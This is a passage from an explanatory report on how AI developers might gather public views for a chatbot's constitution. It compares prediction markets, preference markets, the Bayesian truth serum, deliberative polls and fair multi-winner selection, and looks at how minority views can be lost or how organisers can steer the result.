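The dollar contract in the Senegal example pays out if most respondents to a survey next spring say the chatbot should keep its moral views to itself. Someone who thinks this is 70% likely should be willing to buy the contract for anything under 70 cents, and someone who thinks it is 50% likely should be willing to sell it for anything over 50 cents. In a double auction, traders post offers, and a trade takes place when a buyer's offer meets a seller's. The resulting price is one at which traders who think the outcome is more likely will buy from those who think it is less likely. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) point out in *Are markets more accurate than polls?* that this price is neither an average of opinions nor a count of votes.

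An auction works only if a buyer and a seller turn up with matching offers, and few people may want to bet on a chatbot's manners. The economist Robin Hanson designed software that is always ready to trade. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, argues for a version based on logarithms. The software counts the "yes" contracts (Y) and "no" contracts (N) that it has sold, and calculates:

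C = b × ln(e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b))

A trader pays the amount by which their purchase increases C. The organiser chooses the constant b, which controls how far each trade moves the price. The current price of a "yes" contract is:

price = e^(Y/b) / (e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b))

Suppose b is 100 and nobody has traded yet. C is 100 × ln 2, or 69.3, and the price is 50 cents. A trader buys 50 "yes" contracts. C rises to 100 × ln(e^0.5 + 1), or 97.4, so the trader pays about $28.10, an average of 56 cents each. The price is now 62 cents. If the event happens, the trader receives $50, a profit of $21.90. If it doesn't, the trader loses the $28.10.

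A trader who thinks the event is 70% likely and doesn't mind risk should buy about 35 more contracts, because each one costs less than its expected payout until the price reaches 70 cents. The rule therefore rewards people for moving the price to what they believe. It works even with a single trader because, as Hanson (2003) explains in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, it then acts as a simple formula for scoring one person's forecast. In return, the organiser may lose money, but no more than b × ln 2, or $69.31 here.

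### Nothing settles a question of value

"Honesty matters more than kindness" could easily appear in a constitution, but nobody can write a contract on it, because, like the Senegal question, it has no answer key. If the organisers appoint a judge to decide, traders will bet on what the judge will say. If they hold a vote, traders will bet on the vote. Every workaround replaces the value with something people can observe:

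| Method | What decides the payouts | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional market on an agreed measure of welfare | The measure, some time after the decision | What traders expect a rule to do to that measure |
| Preference market | Usually the market's own prices | What traders expect other traders to pay |
| Market on a future poll | The poll | How traders expect respondents to answer |
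| Bayesian truth serum | Other respondents' answers and predictions | What respondents say they want, with a reward for honesty |

### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

In *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?*, Hanson (2013) proposes futarchy, a system that keeps values out of the market. Voters would say what they want, and speculators would bet on how to get it. Elected representatives would oversee how national welfare is measured, and the government would adopt a policy if the markets implied that it would raise measured welfare. Hanson told the podcast Clearer Thinking that democracy combines a system for aggregating values with one for aggregating information, and that only the second needs replacing.

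For a constitution, the public might vote to judge rules by the percentage of users who say a month later that a conversation helped them. The developer would then open two markets, one that applies if it adopts the rule on moral commentary and one that applies if it doesn't. Each contract would pay a cent per percentage point, and traders would get their money back in the market for the option the developer didn't choose. If the contracts traded at 71 cents with the rule and 66 cents without it, the developer would adopt the rule.

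Under futarchy, the difficult value judgments are all made in choosing the measure. If users dislike commentary on polygyny, silence will score higher on a measure of user satisfaction, regardless of how it affects the women concerned. The developer wanted to ask the public questions like how much those women's interests should count against the users', and futarchy still needs a poll or a deliberation to answer them.

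Conditional prices can also mislead about cause and effect. Suppose 80% of users will be satisfied if the next model turns out well and 60% if it turns out badly, with or without the rule. If the developer would add the rule to a good model but not a bad one, the contracts will trade at 80 cents with the rule and 60 cents without it, even though the rule has no effect on satisfaction. The developer could avoid this by tossing a coin in some cases to decide whether to add the rule, and refunding all bets in the others.

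### Trading ideas like shares

Market researchers have had people trade directly on preferences. For *Securities Trading of Concepts (STOC)*, Dahan, Kim and colleagues (2011) ran eleven preference markets in which business students and managers traded shares in bicycle pumps, laptop bags, cars and ideas for video games. Each person started with some cash and shares and tried to finish with the most valuable portfolio. The researchers valued each share at its closing price in eight of the markets and at its average price during the session in the other three, rather than by any outside event.

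Traders in such a market make money by guessing what other traders will pay. The researchers compare this to the newspaper contests that the economist John Maynard Keynes described in 1936, in which readers won by picking the faces that readers in general would find prettiest. In surveys after some of the sessions, most traders said they based their trades more on what was happening in the game than on their own preferences.

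Even so, prices often matched the results of more conventional research. In the four car markets, prices correlated at 0.72 to 0.97 with a test in which people chose between pictures of the same eight vehicles. But when the analysis of that test accounted for the cars' cost, the correlations fell to between −0.10 and 0.31. The market prices also did not predict the cars' sales over the following six years. People seem to have traded on which cars they liked, without considering what they would have to give up to own one. Markets for principles could have the same problem, because people may like both honesty and kindness without considering which a chatbot should choose when the two conflict.

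The video game markets show more clearly what the prices measured. Before trading, people divided 100 points among the games according to their own preferences, and again according to what they thought others preferred. The table gives the correlations between the averages:

| Market | Prices and own preferences | Prices and guesses about others | Own preferences and guesses about others |
|---|---|---|---|
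| Students trading 8 games from their own class | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Executives trading the same 8 games | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Executives trading 11 games from their own class | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.88 |

Prices followed people's guesses about others more closely than they followed people's own preferences, although the difference in the first row means very little with only eight games. The last column shows a bigger problem for preference markets, because asking people to guess what others liked came closer to the group's actual preferences than trading did in every case. This is partly because people tend to assume others share their tastes. But a developer who wants to know people's own preferences can ask for them directly, without the guesses or the market.

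The first two rows also involve the same eight games, but their prices were almost uncorrelated. The correlation between the two groups' own preferences was only 0.02, so the markets reflected a real difference in taste. A preference market among AI enthusiasts would presumably reveal that group's preferences.

Preference markets are better suited to sorting through a long list. Dahan, Soukhoroukova and Spann (2011) tested 56 smartphone designs and features with 116 business students and 63 employees of a large company. Each person needs to trade only a few of the options, so a developer could screen hundreds of proposed principles this way. Most participants also enjoyed trading more than answering a survey. However, the researchers warn that the market can't measure individual preferences, so a middling price could mean that people are lukewarm or sharply divided. The results can also become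 outdated quickly. In 2005, large majorities in both the surveys and the markets rejected GPS, video cameras and Bluetooth at the prices offered, but phones soon had all three.

### Betting on a future poll

Dahan, Kim and colleagues suggest tying the value of the shares to something outside the market, such as a customer survey. This matters when people misjudge each other's views. Suppose 70% of participants want a chatbot to stay silent on polygyny, but everyone believes that only 40% do. If a share's value depends on the market's own prices, it can stay at 40 cents, and nobody who trades on the mistake will lose money. If the share instead pays a cent for every percentage point of support in a later survey, it will pay 70 cents, and anyone who sold at 40 will have given up 30 cents a share.

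A developer could use prediction markets to estimate the results of a deliberative poll for more rules than the poll could cover. With 100 proposed rules, it could open a market on each, then choose ten at random for the poll and refund the bets on the other 90. Traders would not know in advance which ten would be chosen, so they would have a reason to bet carefully on all 100. The prices for the other 90 would be forecasts of what participants would have concluded. These forecasts would be only as good as the traders' understanding of the public, and publishing the prices before the poll would give respondents forecasts that they might follow.

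Traders may also try to change the result that decides their bets. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) finds that traders on Polymarket, whose odds served as the benchmark for the basketball swarms, bet on cryptocurrency prices and then moved the prices themselves. In July 2026 Polymarket announced that it would settle these contracts on an average price over time, which sharply reduced the manipulation. Traders could be just as tempted to manipulate a poll of a few hundred people, especially if someone with a large bet could join the discussions and argue for one side. Organisers should keep traders out of the sample, and could settle bets on the average of several polls.

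### Paying people for honest opinions

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec of MIT published in 2004, is a way to score survey answers and needs no market. Each respondent gives an answer in private and predicts what percentage of people will give each answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

score = ln(actual share giving the answer / geometric mean of the predicted shares)

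Suppose 40% of respondents want a chatbot to volunteer moral commentary, and each predicts that 40% of people will ask for it. The other 60% want silence, and each predicts that 25% will ask for commentary. The geometric means of the predictions are 30.2% for commentary and 68.6% for silence. "Commentary" therefore scores ln(0.40/0.302), or +0.28, and "silence" scores ln(0.60/0.686), or −0.13.

Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, explain why respondents should expect to score best by answering honestly. People treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so those who want silence expect more people to want it than those who want commentary do. They therefore expect the group to underestimate support for silence, which would give "silence" a good score. Those who want commentary expect the same about their own answer.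 One side will be disappointed, but neither can expect to gain by lying. The proof assumes that respondents update their beliefs in a mathematically ideal way and expect others to be honest, and Weaver and Prelec doubt that any real survey fully meets its assumptions.

To test whether the method works anyway, they asked people which names and terms they recognised from a list that included invented ones. In a study of 133 people, those who earned ten cents for each item they said they recognised claimed to know 42% of the invented items. When the truth serum also determined who won a $25 bonus, the figure fell to 14%.

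Another of their experiments comes closer to values. Participants voted on whether everyone in the study should donate $4 to the National Endowment for the Arts, an American agency that funds arts projects:

| Type of vote | In favour of donating |
|---|---|
| Real, with the majority's choice binding on everyone | 44% |
| Hypothetical | 76% |
| Hypothetical, with truth-serum payments | 47% |
| Hypothetical, with truth-serum payments and practice | 50% |

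Only 114 people took part across the four groups, so the true percentages could be quite different. The gap between the real and hypothetical votes is still large enough to worry a developer, since nearly every survey about AI principles is hypothetical. The payments may have made people more honest, or reminded them to imagine spending their own money. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, the truth serum reduced this kind of exaggeration but didn't eliminate it.

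The blog post *Surprising Popularity* points out that methods like this don't require the organiser to learn the truth later, so they can cover questions such as the morality of abortion. It also describes a version that treats the surprisingly common answer as more likely to be true. That would be a poor way to choose a moral rule. In the example above, it would select "commentary", which 60% of people don't want, just because people underestimated its support. A developer could instead use the scores to pay respondents and then count their answers in the ordinary way. Weaver and Prelec warn that the payments make anonymity harder, so the method may be a poor fit for very sensitive questions.

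### Markets compared with just asking

Prediction markets have a good record on questions of fact. Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Distilling the wisdom of crowds*, randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to trade on 261 world events or to state probabilities in a poll. Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the poll answers. However, according to Penn Almanac's *Prediction Polls More Accurate Than Prediction Markets*, the best forecasts in the study came from polling people who worked in teams and combining their answers with a statistical algorithm.

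Dana and colleagues compared the two methods within the same group of people. Their 535 volunteers traded on 113 questions, such as whether Angela Merkel would win the next German election, and had to state their own probability before each trade. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is 0 for a perfect forecast, 0.5 for always saying 50%, and 2 for being certain and wrong:

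| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Simple average of stated probabilities | 0.283 |
| Using only the latest 20% | 0.249 |
| Also giving more weight to people with a good record | 0.217 |
| Also moving the result away from 50% | 0.210 |
| Market price | 0.227 |
| Market price averaged with the 0.210 forecast | 0.210 |

The difference between the market and the best version of just asking people for probabilities was not statistically significant. Combining the two did significantly better than the market alone, so people's stated probabilities contained information that the prices did not reflect. But they could see the market price when they stated their probabilities, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would have done without a market.

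The adjustments that made the polls competitive don't work for values. Nobody has a record of being right about whether honesty matters more than kindness. The last adjustment raises a 60% forecast to 69%, which is sensible when many people each hold part of the evidence. But if 60% of the public want a rule, reporting 69% would overstate their support.

Markets make similar adjustments automatically, because traders who do well have more money to bet next time. In Dana and colleagues' market, the ten most active people accounted for 44% of the shares ordered. Their greater influence is useful if they are better forecasters, but unjustified if the aim is to count everyone's values equally. In a standard model where traders bet to make their money grow as fast as possible, the price is the average of their beliefs weighted by their wealth. Suppose nine people with $10 each think a rule has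 a 20% chance of winning public support, and one person with $210 thinks it has an 80% chance. The average belief is 26%, but the price is 62 cents. Giving everyone the same budget removes this inequality only until the first bets pay out.

### How easily someone can move a price

A company or campaign might bet on a principle to make it look more popular than it is. In theory, other traders will profit by betting against anyone who pushes a price too far. Dana and colleagues cite a 2006 laboratory experiment by Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter as evidence that such manipulation usually fails and can make prices more informative by giving honest traders more to win.

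A much larger field experiment was less reassuring. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, studied 817 markets on Manifold, a site that mostly uses play money. They randomly assigned each price to be raised by 5 percentage points, lowered by 5 or left alone. Other traders partly reversed the changes, mainly in the first week, but the effects were still visible after 60 days. A follow-up in markets whose currency could be exchanged for dollars gave broadly similar results. Prices were harder to manipulate in markets with more traders and activity, and where another site was running a market on the same question.

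A market about a clause in a constitution would probably have few traders and no outside odds to check against. Manipulating it could also be very cheap. In the example with b = 100, raising the price from 50 to 55 cents takes about $10.50, but the manipulator gets contracts in return, so the expected loss is only about 50 cents if the true probability is 50%. Making b a hundred times larger would raise that loss to about $50, but it would also raise the organiser's maximum loss to $6,931.

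A preference market that pays out on its own prices has even less protection. Someone who pushes up the price of a principle also raises the payout on its shares, so traders who bet against the change can't count on a later event to prove them right.

### What a market could tell the authors of a constitution

Markets are most useful for the factual questions behind a disagreement about values, such as whether users ignore moral advice they didn't ask for. A developer could run a market on what share of users will turn that advice off within three months, or on whether a stricter medical rule will make the model refuse more reasonable questions. It could also run one on whether next year's deliberative poll will reverse this year's result. Each contract needs a date, a precise measure and someone without a stake in the answer to measure it.

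Even for these questions, a developer may not need a market. In Dana and colleagues' study, stated probabilities did better than market prices when the answer was months away and buyers' and sellers' prices were far apart. Those conditions are probably usual for questions about a constitution. It would often be simpler to ask a panel of good forecasters for their probabilities and score them later.

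With either method, the developer still has to decide how much the predicted effect matters. A forecast might show that a strict honesty rule would make 8% more users abandon a conversation about a frightening diagnosis. The public would have to decide, by voting or deliberating, whether honesty justifies that increase.

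## What happens to minority views

Whichever method a developer uses, some people won't get the rule they wanted, because everyone uses the same model. A separate problem is that a view can get lost before the developer sees the results, so that the developer never learns how many people held it, or that anyone did.

Suppose a developer asks 100 people whether a chatbot should offer moral views that the user hasn't asked for. Eighty say it shouldn't. The other 20 want it to point out harm to women, even unprompted.

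### How 20 people out of 100 can disappear

If 20 people in a group of 100 disagree with the rest, they lose a yes-or-no vote by 80 to 20, but the totals still show their view. They do worse when the developer chooses several principles at once. Suppose each person ticks five principles on a long list, and the five with the most ticks win. If the 80 all tick the same five and the 20 all tick five others, the majority's principles get 80 ticks each and the minority's get 20. A fifth of the people then get none of the principles they chose.

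In a discussion, the 20 people in the minority can go unheard. If the developer splits the 100 at random into ten groups of ten, about one group will contain none of the 20. Some of the 20 will also say nothing. In the college poll that Goyal and colleagues studied, an average of 28.4% of a group's members made no statement on a given proposal. If the 20 stay silent at that rate, about two of the ten groups will hear nobody argue the minority's side. If half of the 20 stay silent because they can tell they are outnumbered, that rises to about a third of the groups.

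Live feedback can draw the 20 towards everyone else, as it drew many participants in the school-subjects experiment towards the group's median. Willcox and colleagues also found that individual answers to the question about drug education were less spread out over the session than at the first pull. Suppose the 80 rate the importance of moral commentary at 2 out of 5 and the 20 rate it at 5. If nine of the 20 move to the median, only 11 people still rate it at 5, and the swarm's single answer is 2. Surveying participants again in private could show whether the nine had changed their minds.

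Finally, a summary can leave out the 20. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* reports a test in which 1,000 Americans wrote opinions on tariffs and another 1,000 wrote about how AI changes their lives. They said whether they thought their opinion differed from most people's. Eighteen language models summarised the opinions, and another model, trained on human ratings, scored how well each summary captured each opinion, from 0 to 1. Summaries scored lower on the opinions of people who thought they were in a minority. The gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs but only about 0.02 on AI. For comparison, the best and worst models' overall scores differed by 0.07.

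When the researchers picked people at random instead, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so the size of the minority doesn't explain the larger gap. The scores are only a rough guide, because the scoring model's ratings correlated at just 0.48 with those of human judges.

Asking people whether they are in a minority is also a poor way to find unusual opinions. The researchers used software to pick out opinions unlike the rest. Of all the people who either felt outnumbered or had written one of these opinions, fewer than 10% were in both groups. One person who felt outnumbered had written only that they weren't sure about tariffs, as many others had. Another held the rare view that tariffs helped start conversations about race, but didn't feel outnumbered. Summaries represented both groups less well than other people. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026)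 describes a possible remedy, in which the model counts how often each opinion occurs before it writes anything.

A consensus threshold can remove the 20's principle even when everyone has heard it. To get a high consensus score on Polis, a statement needs support in every opinion group. The following scores assume that the software has put the 80 and the 20 in separate groups:

| Principle | The 80 who agree | The 20 who agree | Consensus score |
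|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out moral commentary | 80 | 2 | 0.13 |
| Point out harm to women without being asked | 10 | 20 | 0.13 |
| Describe the effects on women if the user asks | 60 | 15 | 0.54 |

With a threshold of 0.5, only the last principle passes. The 20 can block the majority's principle but can't get their own adopted. This may well be the best rule for a divided public, but someone who saw only that principle would not know the public was divided. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) makes a related criticism of Anthropic's public constitution, which left out the values of one opinion group.

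### Whether discussion makes groups more extreme

Even if all 20 speak up, discussion may work against them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that groups tend to end up with a more extreme version of the view they started with, an effect called group polarisation. In a group split eight to two, most of the arguments will favour the eight. Sunstein (2000) cites evidence that members also become more reluctant to mention facts that contradict the emerging view. *On a danger of deliberative democracy* gives the example of jurors who privately favour damages of $1 million at the median and $1.5 million on average. Group polarisation predicts that they will agree on more than most of them would have awarded alone.

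The best data on whether this happens in organised deliberation come from 21 deliberative polls, in which 5,736 people in 372 small groups discussed 139 issues. Researchers looked for three distortions in 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue. Homogenisation means that a group's answers move closer together. Polarisation means that its average moves towards the nearer end of the scale. Domination means that its average moves towards the starting view of its socially advantaged members (men, or people with more education or income). Opinions ran from 0 to 1:

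| Distortion | How often it occurred | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenisation | 59.5% | Standard deviation fell by 0.013 |
| Polarisation | 45.4% | Average moved 0.022 away from the nearer extreme |
| Domination | 44.7% to 48.5%, depending on the kind of advantage | Between 0.015 away from the advantaged and 0.008 towards them |

These changes are tiny, even though the average person's answer moved by about 0.20. Advantaged members even moved slightly further towards disadvantaged members than disadvantaged members moved towards them.

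This is strong evidence that discussion doesn't always make groups more extreme, but it is less reassuring about the 20. The analysis had no control groups, so discussion may not have caused the homogenisation. In the two polls with Meta that Goyal and colleagues studied, people who only repeated the survey also came to agree more on almost every question. The lack of controls could also hide some polarisation. A random group that starts near one end of the scale partly by chance will tend to drift back, which could cancel out a real push towards the extreme. Some of the researchers run deliberative polls themselves.

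The domination figures concern social status, but people with an unusual opinion may be neither poor nor badly educated. The 20 could include many well-paid men and still give way to the 80. Lindell notes that moderation is normally seen as the desirable outcome of deliberation. But moderation can mean that nobody argues for the 20's view any more.

Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019) also reply to Sunstein in *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*. They analysed a large randomised experiment using a statistical method that separates real changes in people's preferences from measurement error. The changes looked more like persuasion than like the polarisation that Sunstein's argument predicts.

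The two sides may be describing different kinds of discussion. Deliberative polls mix people at random, give them balanced briefings, discourage shows of hands and don't ask for a joint decision. A group of like-minded people who have to agree on a jury award has none of these safeguards. Results from deliberative polls may therefore not apply to a developer's workshop that ends with a group statement.

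The same caution applies to research on who speaks. In deliberative polls, disadvantaged participants have spoken for about as long as advantaged ones. But in a 2012 experiment, Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker found that women spoke much less than men when they were outnumbered in groups that decided by majority vote. The gap disappeared when groups with few women had to decide unanimously. One likely reason is that a majority can't ignore people whose agreement it needs. If the same is true of opinion minorities, a unanimity rule would help the 20 be heard, but it would also put them under more pressure to give in.

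### When a committed minority takes over

A live process can also give the 20 too much influence. In DeGroot's averaging model, stubborn people have more influence on the final answer. Suppose the 80 give their own answers a weight of 0.5, while the 20 give theirs a weight of 0.9. Each of the 80 then has an influence of 1/(1 − 0.5), or 2, and each of the 20 has an influence of 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. The totals are 160 for the majority and 200 for the minority. If the 80 start at 0 on a scale of moral commentary and the 20 start at 10, a survey would give an average of 2, but the discussion would end at about 5.6.

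Couzin, Ioannou and colleagues studied this problem with computer models and a schooling fish, the golden shiner, in *Uninformed Individuals Promote Democratic Consensus in Animal Groups* (2011). They trained more fish to swim towards a blue target than towards a yellow one, which the species naturally prefers (Princeton University, *Less knowledge, more power*, 2011). Under a wide range of conditions, a minority with a strong preference could decide where the whole group went, but adding individuals with no preference gave control back to the majority.

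The University of Bristol explains why. Everyone tends to follow what looks like the most popular view, but strongly opinionated individuals resist. Because they don't compromise, their view looks more popular than it is. Individuals without a preference respond quickly to the actual numbers, which weakens the illusion. (The averaging model can't reproduce this part of the result. People with no view would just pull the average towards wherever they happened to start, because nobody in that model follows the larger side.)

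This result comes from fish in a tank and may not hold for people debating moral commentary. Milius reports in *Uncommitted newbies can foil forceful few* that Couzin was not arguing for a badly informed electorate and wanted experiments on how uncommitted people affect human groups. Even if the result does carry over, it protects majorities. Adding 50 indifferent people to a swarm might stop the 20 from taking over, but it would also make the 20 easier to ignore.

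Experiments with people suggest that a committed minority may need to reach a certain size to change a group's choice. In a 2018 study, Damon Centola and colleagues paid people in online groups when they and their partner gave a picture the same name. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added people who always used a different one. The group tended to switch when these people made up about 25% of it, and to keep the old name when they made up less.

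By that standard, the 20 would fail but 25 people might succeed. The threshold is only a rough guide, because it depends on the setting and people don't much care what a picture is called. Participants also earned money only by matching each other, so they gained by switching once enough others had. Participants in a puck-based swarm have a similar incentive when they get nothing unless they agree. In a private ballot, voters gain nothing by matching each other, so 25 committed people still cast 25 votes for their view.

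In a live session, how long people hold out for a view may therefore matter more than how many of them hold it or how good their reasons are. The 20's view disappears from the result if they give way easily, but may determine it if they are stubborn enough. A developer who sees only the final answer can't tell which happened.

### A fair share of five principles

The most direct way to keep a minority from losing every place on the list is to change how the developer picks the five principles. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats choosing a constitution as a multi-winner election, with values as the candidates. Researchers have long studied such elections, mainly to find rules that give each group of voters its fair share of the seats.

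Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, apply this idea to written statements. Their guarantee, called balanced justified representation, works by looking for groups with a legitimate complaint. Suppose *n* people are to be represented by a list of *k* statements. The organiser assigns each person to one statement, with *n*/*k* people per statement (rounded up or down if necessary). The list meets the guarantee if there is a way to do this so that no group fits all of the following description:

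- It has at least *n*/*k* members.
- There is some statement, on the list or not, that every member would rate at or above a certain level.
- Every member rates the statement they were assigned below that level.

With 100 people and five principles, *n*/*k* is 20, so the 20 are just a large enough group to deserve a principle. A list of five majority principles fails, because all 20 would give top marks to "point out harm to women" and none would give them to the principle they were assigned. A list of four majority principles plus "point out harm to women" passes if the other 80 are happy with their four.

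A list with one principle from each side gives both equal space, even if far more people hold one view. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a sequel also called *Generative Social Choice*, illustrate the problem with nine people who believe something and one who believes the opposite. A summary that gave each side one statement of the same length would include everyone but mislead readers about how the group was split.

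The guarantee is limited. It doesn't cover a group of 19, or a group of 20 split between two versions of their principle, neither of which they all rate highly. It is also met if just one of the 20 is assigned a majority principle and gives it top marks, because the other 19 are too few to qualify on their own. A longer list offers more protection, since with ten principles a group needs only ten members.

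To produce such a list, Fish and colleagues use a language model for two jobs, which are to write new statements and to predict how each person would rate them. With 100 people and five statements, the procedure is as follows:

1. Find the statement that some group of 20 people would rate most highly, judging each group by its least satisfied member.
2. Add the statement to the list and set aside the 20 people who like it most.
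3. Repeat with the people who are left until the list has five statements.

Fish and colleagues prove that this procedure meets the guarantee if the model performs both tasks perfectly. In practice it makes mistakes: when two real ratings differed, the model's predictions put them in the right order 86.7% of the time.

The researchers tried the procedure on abortion, with 100 Americans who explained their views in writing. Of the five statements it produced, three were clearly pro-choice and one was pro-life. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but support for keeping it legal in cases of special hardship. The researchers then showed the statements to 100 new people and assigned 20 to each statement. Eighty-four said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one gave a rating below "well".

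The procedure explains only part of these high ratings. The researchers chose the assignments after seeing the ratings, to maximize the average. They also had the same language model write five representative statements without the procedure, and 78 people gave that list one of the top two ratings. Most of the benefit may come from publishing five statements instead of one.

The procedure's advantage was clearer when the researchers looked for groups with a complaint. The largest such group had five members for the procedure's list and nine for the simpler list. The five all gave the top rating to a statement that would ban abortion in every case. Both groups are well short of the 20 members needed to violate the guarantee, though the researchers checked each list only against the statements on the other.

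Boehmer and colleagues replace the fixed number of statements with a limit on total length. If the 100 people share a list of 200 words, the 20 control 40 words. The 80 can use their 160 words for one detailed principle or several short ones. In tests on drug reviews and suggestions for improving a city, this method did better than four simpler ones, especially for the people the lists represented worst. However, a language model produced the ratings, since the researchers couldn't ask the original writers. For between 5% and 19% of the alternative statements they checked, some group still had a legitimate complaint.

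Because the model can misjudge people, Fish and colleagues recommend that participants check the result when a decision is important. They would vote on the proposed list and on statements that other participants had written. The organiser would adopt the list only if none of those statements revealed a large enough group with a complaint. This would suit a constitution well because the final test relies on what people say they want rather than on a model's predictions.

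### A list of opinions is not yet a rule

A constitution has to resolve contradictions, because a chatbot can't both volunteer moral commentary and leave it out. The statements on abortion could contradict each other because their purpose was to describe what people think. If the five principles cover different subjects, the 20 can have the one they care about most while the 80 get their way on the other four. If all five cover the same subject, the developer still has to turn them into one rule.

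One option is to represent the disagreement in the chatbot's answers. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) uses the same theory of representation to decide which sides of an issue an AI system should cover. If there is room for five sides, any group that makes up a fifth of the population and has similar enough views gets one. A position qualifies based on how many people hold it, regardless of how plausible it seems to the developer. The system then aims for answers that the different sides approve of equally, which gives a small side more weight than its numbers would. A user who asked about polygyny would get an answer that the 20 found about as acceptable as the 80 did.

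Counting supporters can't protect every minority, because some groups are too small to qualify for a place on any short list. If 3 of the 100 belonged to a religious minority that the chatbot tended to insult, the list would need at least 34 principles before the guarantee covered them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* compares this with constitutional law, which protects minority rights against ordinary majorities. It argues that models need higher-level principles for balancing the values in their constitution. The public could help write those principles, but a simple majority vote would be a poor way to choose them.

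### Accepting a decision one has lost

The 20 may still lose after a fair hearing. Political scientists call the losing side's willingness to accept a decision as legitimate "losers' consent". *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether showing people the views behind a decision makes them more willing to accept it.

Researchers asked 181 Americans to vote on three proposals: to raise the minimum wage to $30 an hour, to consider race and gender in hiring, and to hire domestically before considering foreign applicants. About half had first talked to an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions. Separately, about half saw a chart of other participants, arranged by how strongly a language model predicted they would support the proposal. Those who saw the chart could listen to recordings of people explaining their experiences, and had to explore three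 profiles from across the range of opinion. The researchers then told all participants that the decision had gone against them.

People who saw the chart trusted the outcome more, by 0.71 standard deviations, and better understood how the group had reached it. They also seemed somewhat more willing to abide by it, though that result was less certain. Their support for the policies themselves did not measurably change. This is useful for a developer because it suggests that people can become more willing to accept a rule without changing their values.

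The benefit was much smaller for people who had also given an interview. The researchers' estimates imply that the chart raised their trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that people who had been interviewed felt more invested and so reacted worse to losing. Participants in a real consultation would probably be more like the people interviewed than like those who had only voted. The interview made people feel more heard but had no clear effect on trust by itself.

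The experiment also shows that people can trust a misleading picture. The recordings were genuine, but to make each person lose, the researchers chose which participants appeared on the chart so that their average predicted support matched the announced result. One person suspected that the percentages weren't real, but hearing their own recording reassured them. A developer therefore can't treat high trust as proof that a process was fair, and should let outsiders check the totals.

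In follow-up interviews, people on the losing side wanted reasons. One asked for a sentence or two on why a proposal had failed. Another objected that majority support was not a reason, because it didn't show whether the policy would be good for business.

A developer could meet these requests by publishing the dissent alongside the rule, much as courts publish the opinions of judges who disagree with a ruling. For the rule on moral commentary, the developer would report that 20 of the 100 people wanted the chatbot to point out harm to women. The developer would also give their best argument and explain why it had not adopted their principle. Fulay and colleagues didn't test a written dissent, so its effect on trust is uncertain. But it would leave a record for the next revision, when 40 people might hold that view instead of 20. The 20 people should approve the wording, since an AI summary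 could leave out what made their view different.

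## How organisers, facilitators and intruders can steer the result

In Fulay and colleagues' experiment, the chart increased people's trust in the outcome, even though the researchers had chosen the people shown on it to fit a predetermined result. Organisers of real consultations have to make similar choices, usually without meaning to mislead anyone.

### Seven points of control

The table lists the main choices in the order in which they usually come up, again using the rule on moral commentary:

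| Choice | How it could tilt the result | Methods it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Recruiting mostly through a women's rights group, or mostly among keen chatbot users | All |
| How the question is worded | Asking about "lecturing users" or about "pointing out harm" | All |
| Which options or opening statements appear | Offering three versions of silence and one of commentary | All, though less so where participants write their own statements |
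| What the briefing says | Covering complaints about preachy chatbots but not the effects on women | Deliberative polls, and anything else with background material |
| How moderators intervene | Asking only one side for its reasons | Deliberative polls, other live discussions and conversational swarms |
| How much each person counts | Giving more weight to people who seem sure of themselves | Both kinds of swarm, prediction markets and weighted surveys |
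| Who writes the summary | Leaving out an argument | AI mediators, conversational swarms, and any survey with written answers |

A static poll is open to at least the first three, so a developer can't solve the problem by avoiding live methods. A poll is easier to check, though, because anyone can read the questionnaire afterwards and object to the wording, while only people who were in the room or have seen a recording can object to a moderator's tone of voice.

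Recruitment matters most when people choose whether to come. Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*, give the example of participatory budgeting in Porto Alegre, Brazil, where residents help decide how to spend public money. The meetings attract people who want particular projects for their own neighbourhoods. A company that invited its most enthusiastic users to write its AI's constitution could likewise attract people who want particular behaviour for their own uses.

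A fair-looking rule for choosing what participants see can leave the organiser a lot of freedom. A common rule, justified representation, ensures that opinions with enough supporters get onto the list. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) points out that two very popular opinions may be enough to satisfy the rule on a list of seven. The organiser could then fill the other five places with arguments for silence, and participants would see six opinions on one side and one on the other. The balanced version of the rule that Fish and colleagues use is meant to prevent this.

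### Moderators who take sides

Spada and Vreeland (2013), in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, ran an experiment with 107 students in a politics course at Yale. The students decided by binding majority vote how the course would assess them. They split into 24 groups, discussed the written work for 15 minutes and voted by secret ballot, then did the same for the exams. They did not know they were in an experiment.

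Each group's moderator followed a script that the researchers had randomly chosen to be neutral or to favour one of the options. Moderators with a partisan script read out three statements supporting their side, at the beginning, middle and end. Otherwise they could only nod or shake their heads, and they complained afterwards that the script had left them too little room to influence anyone.

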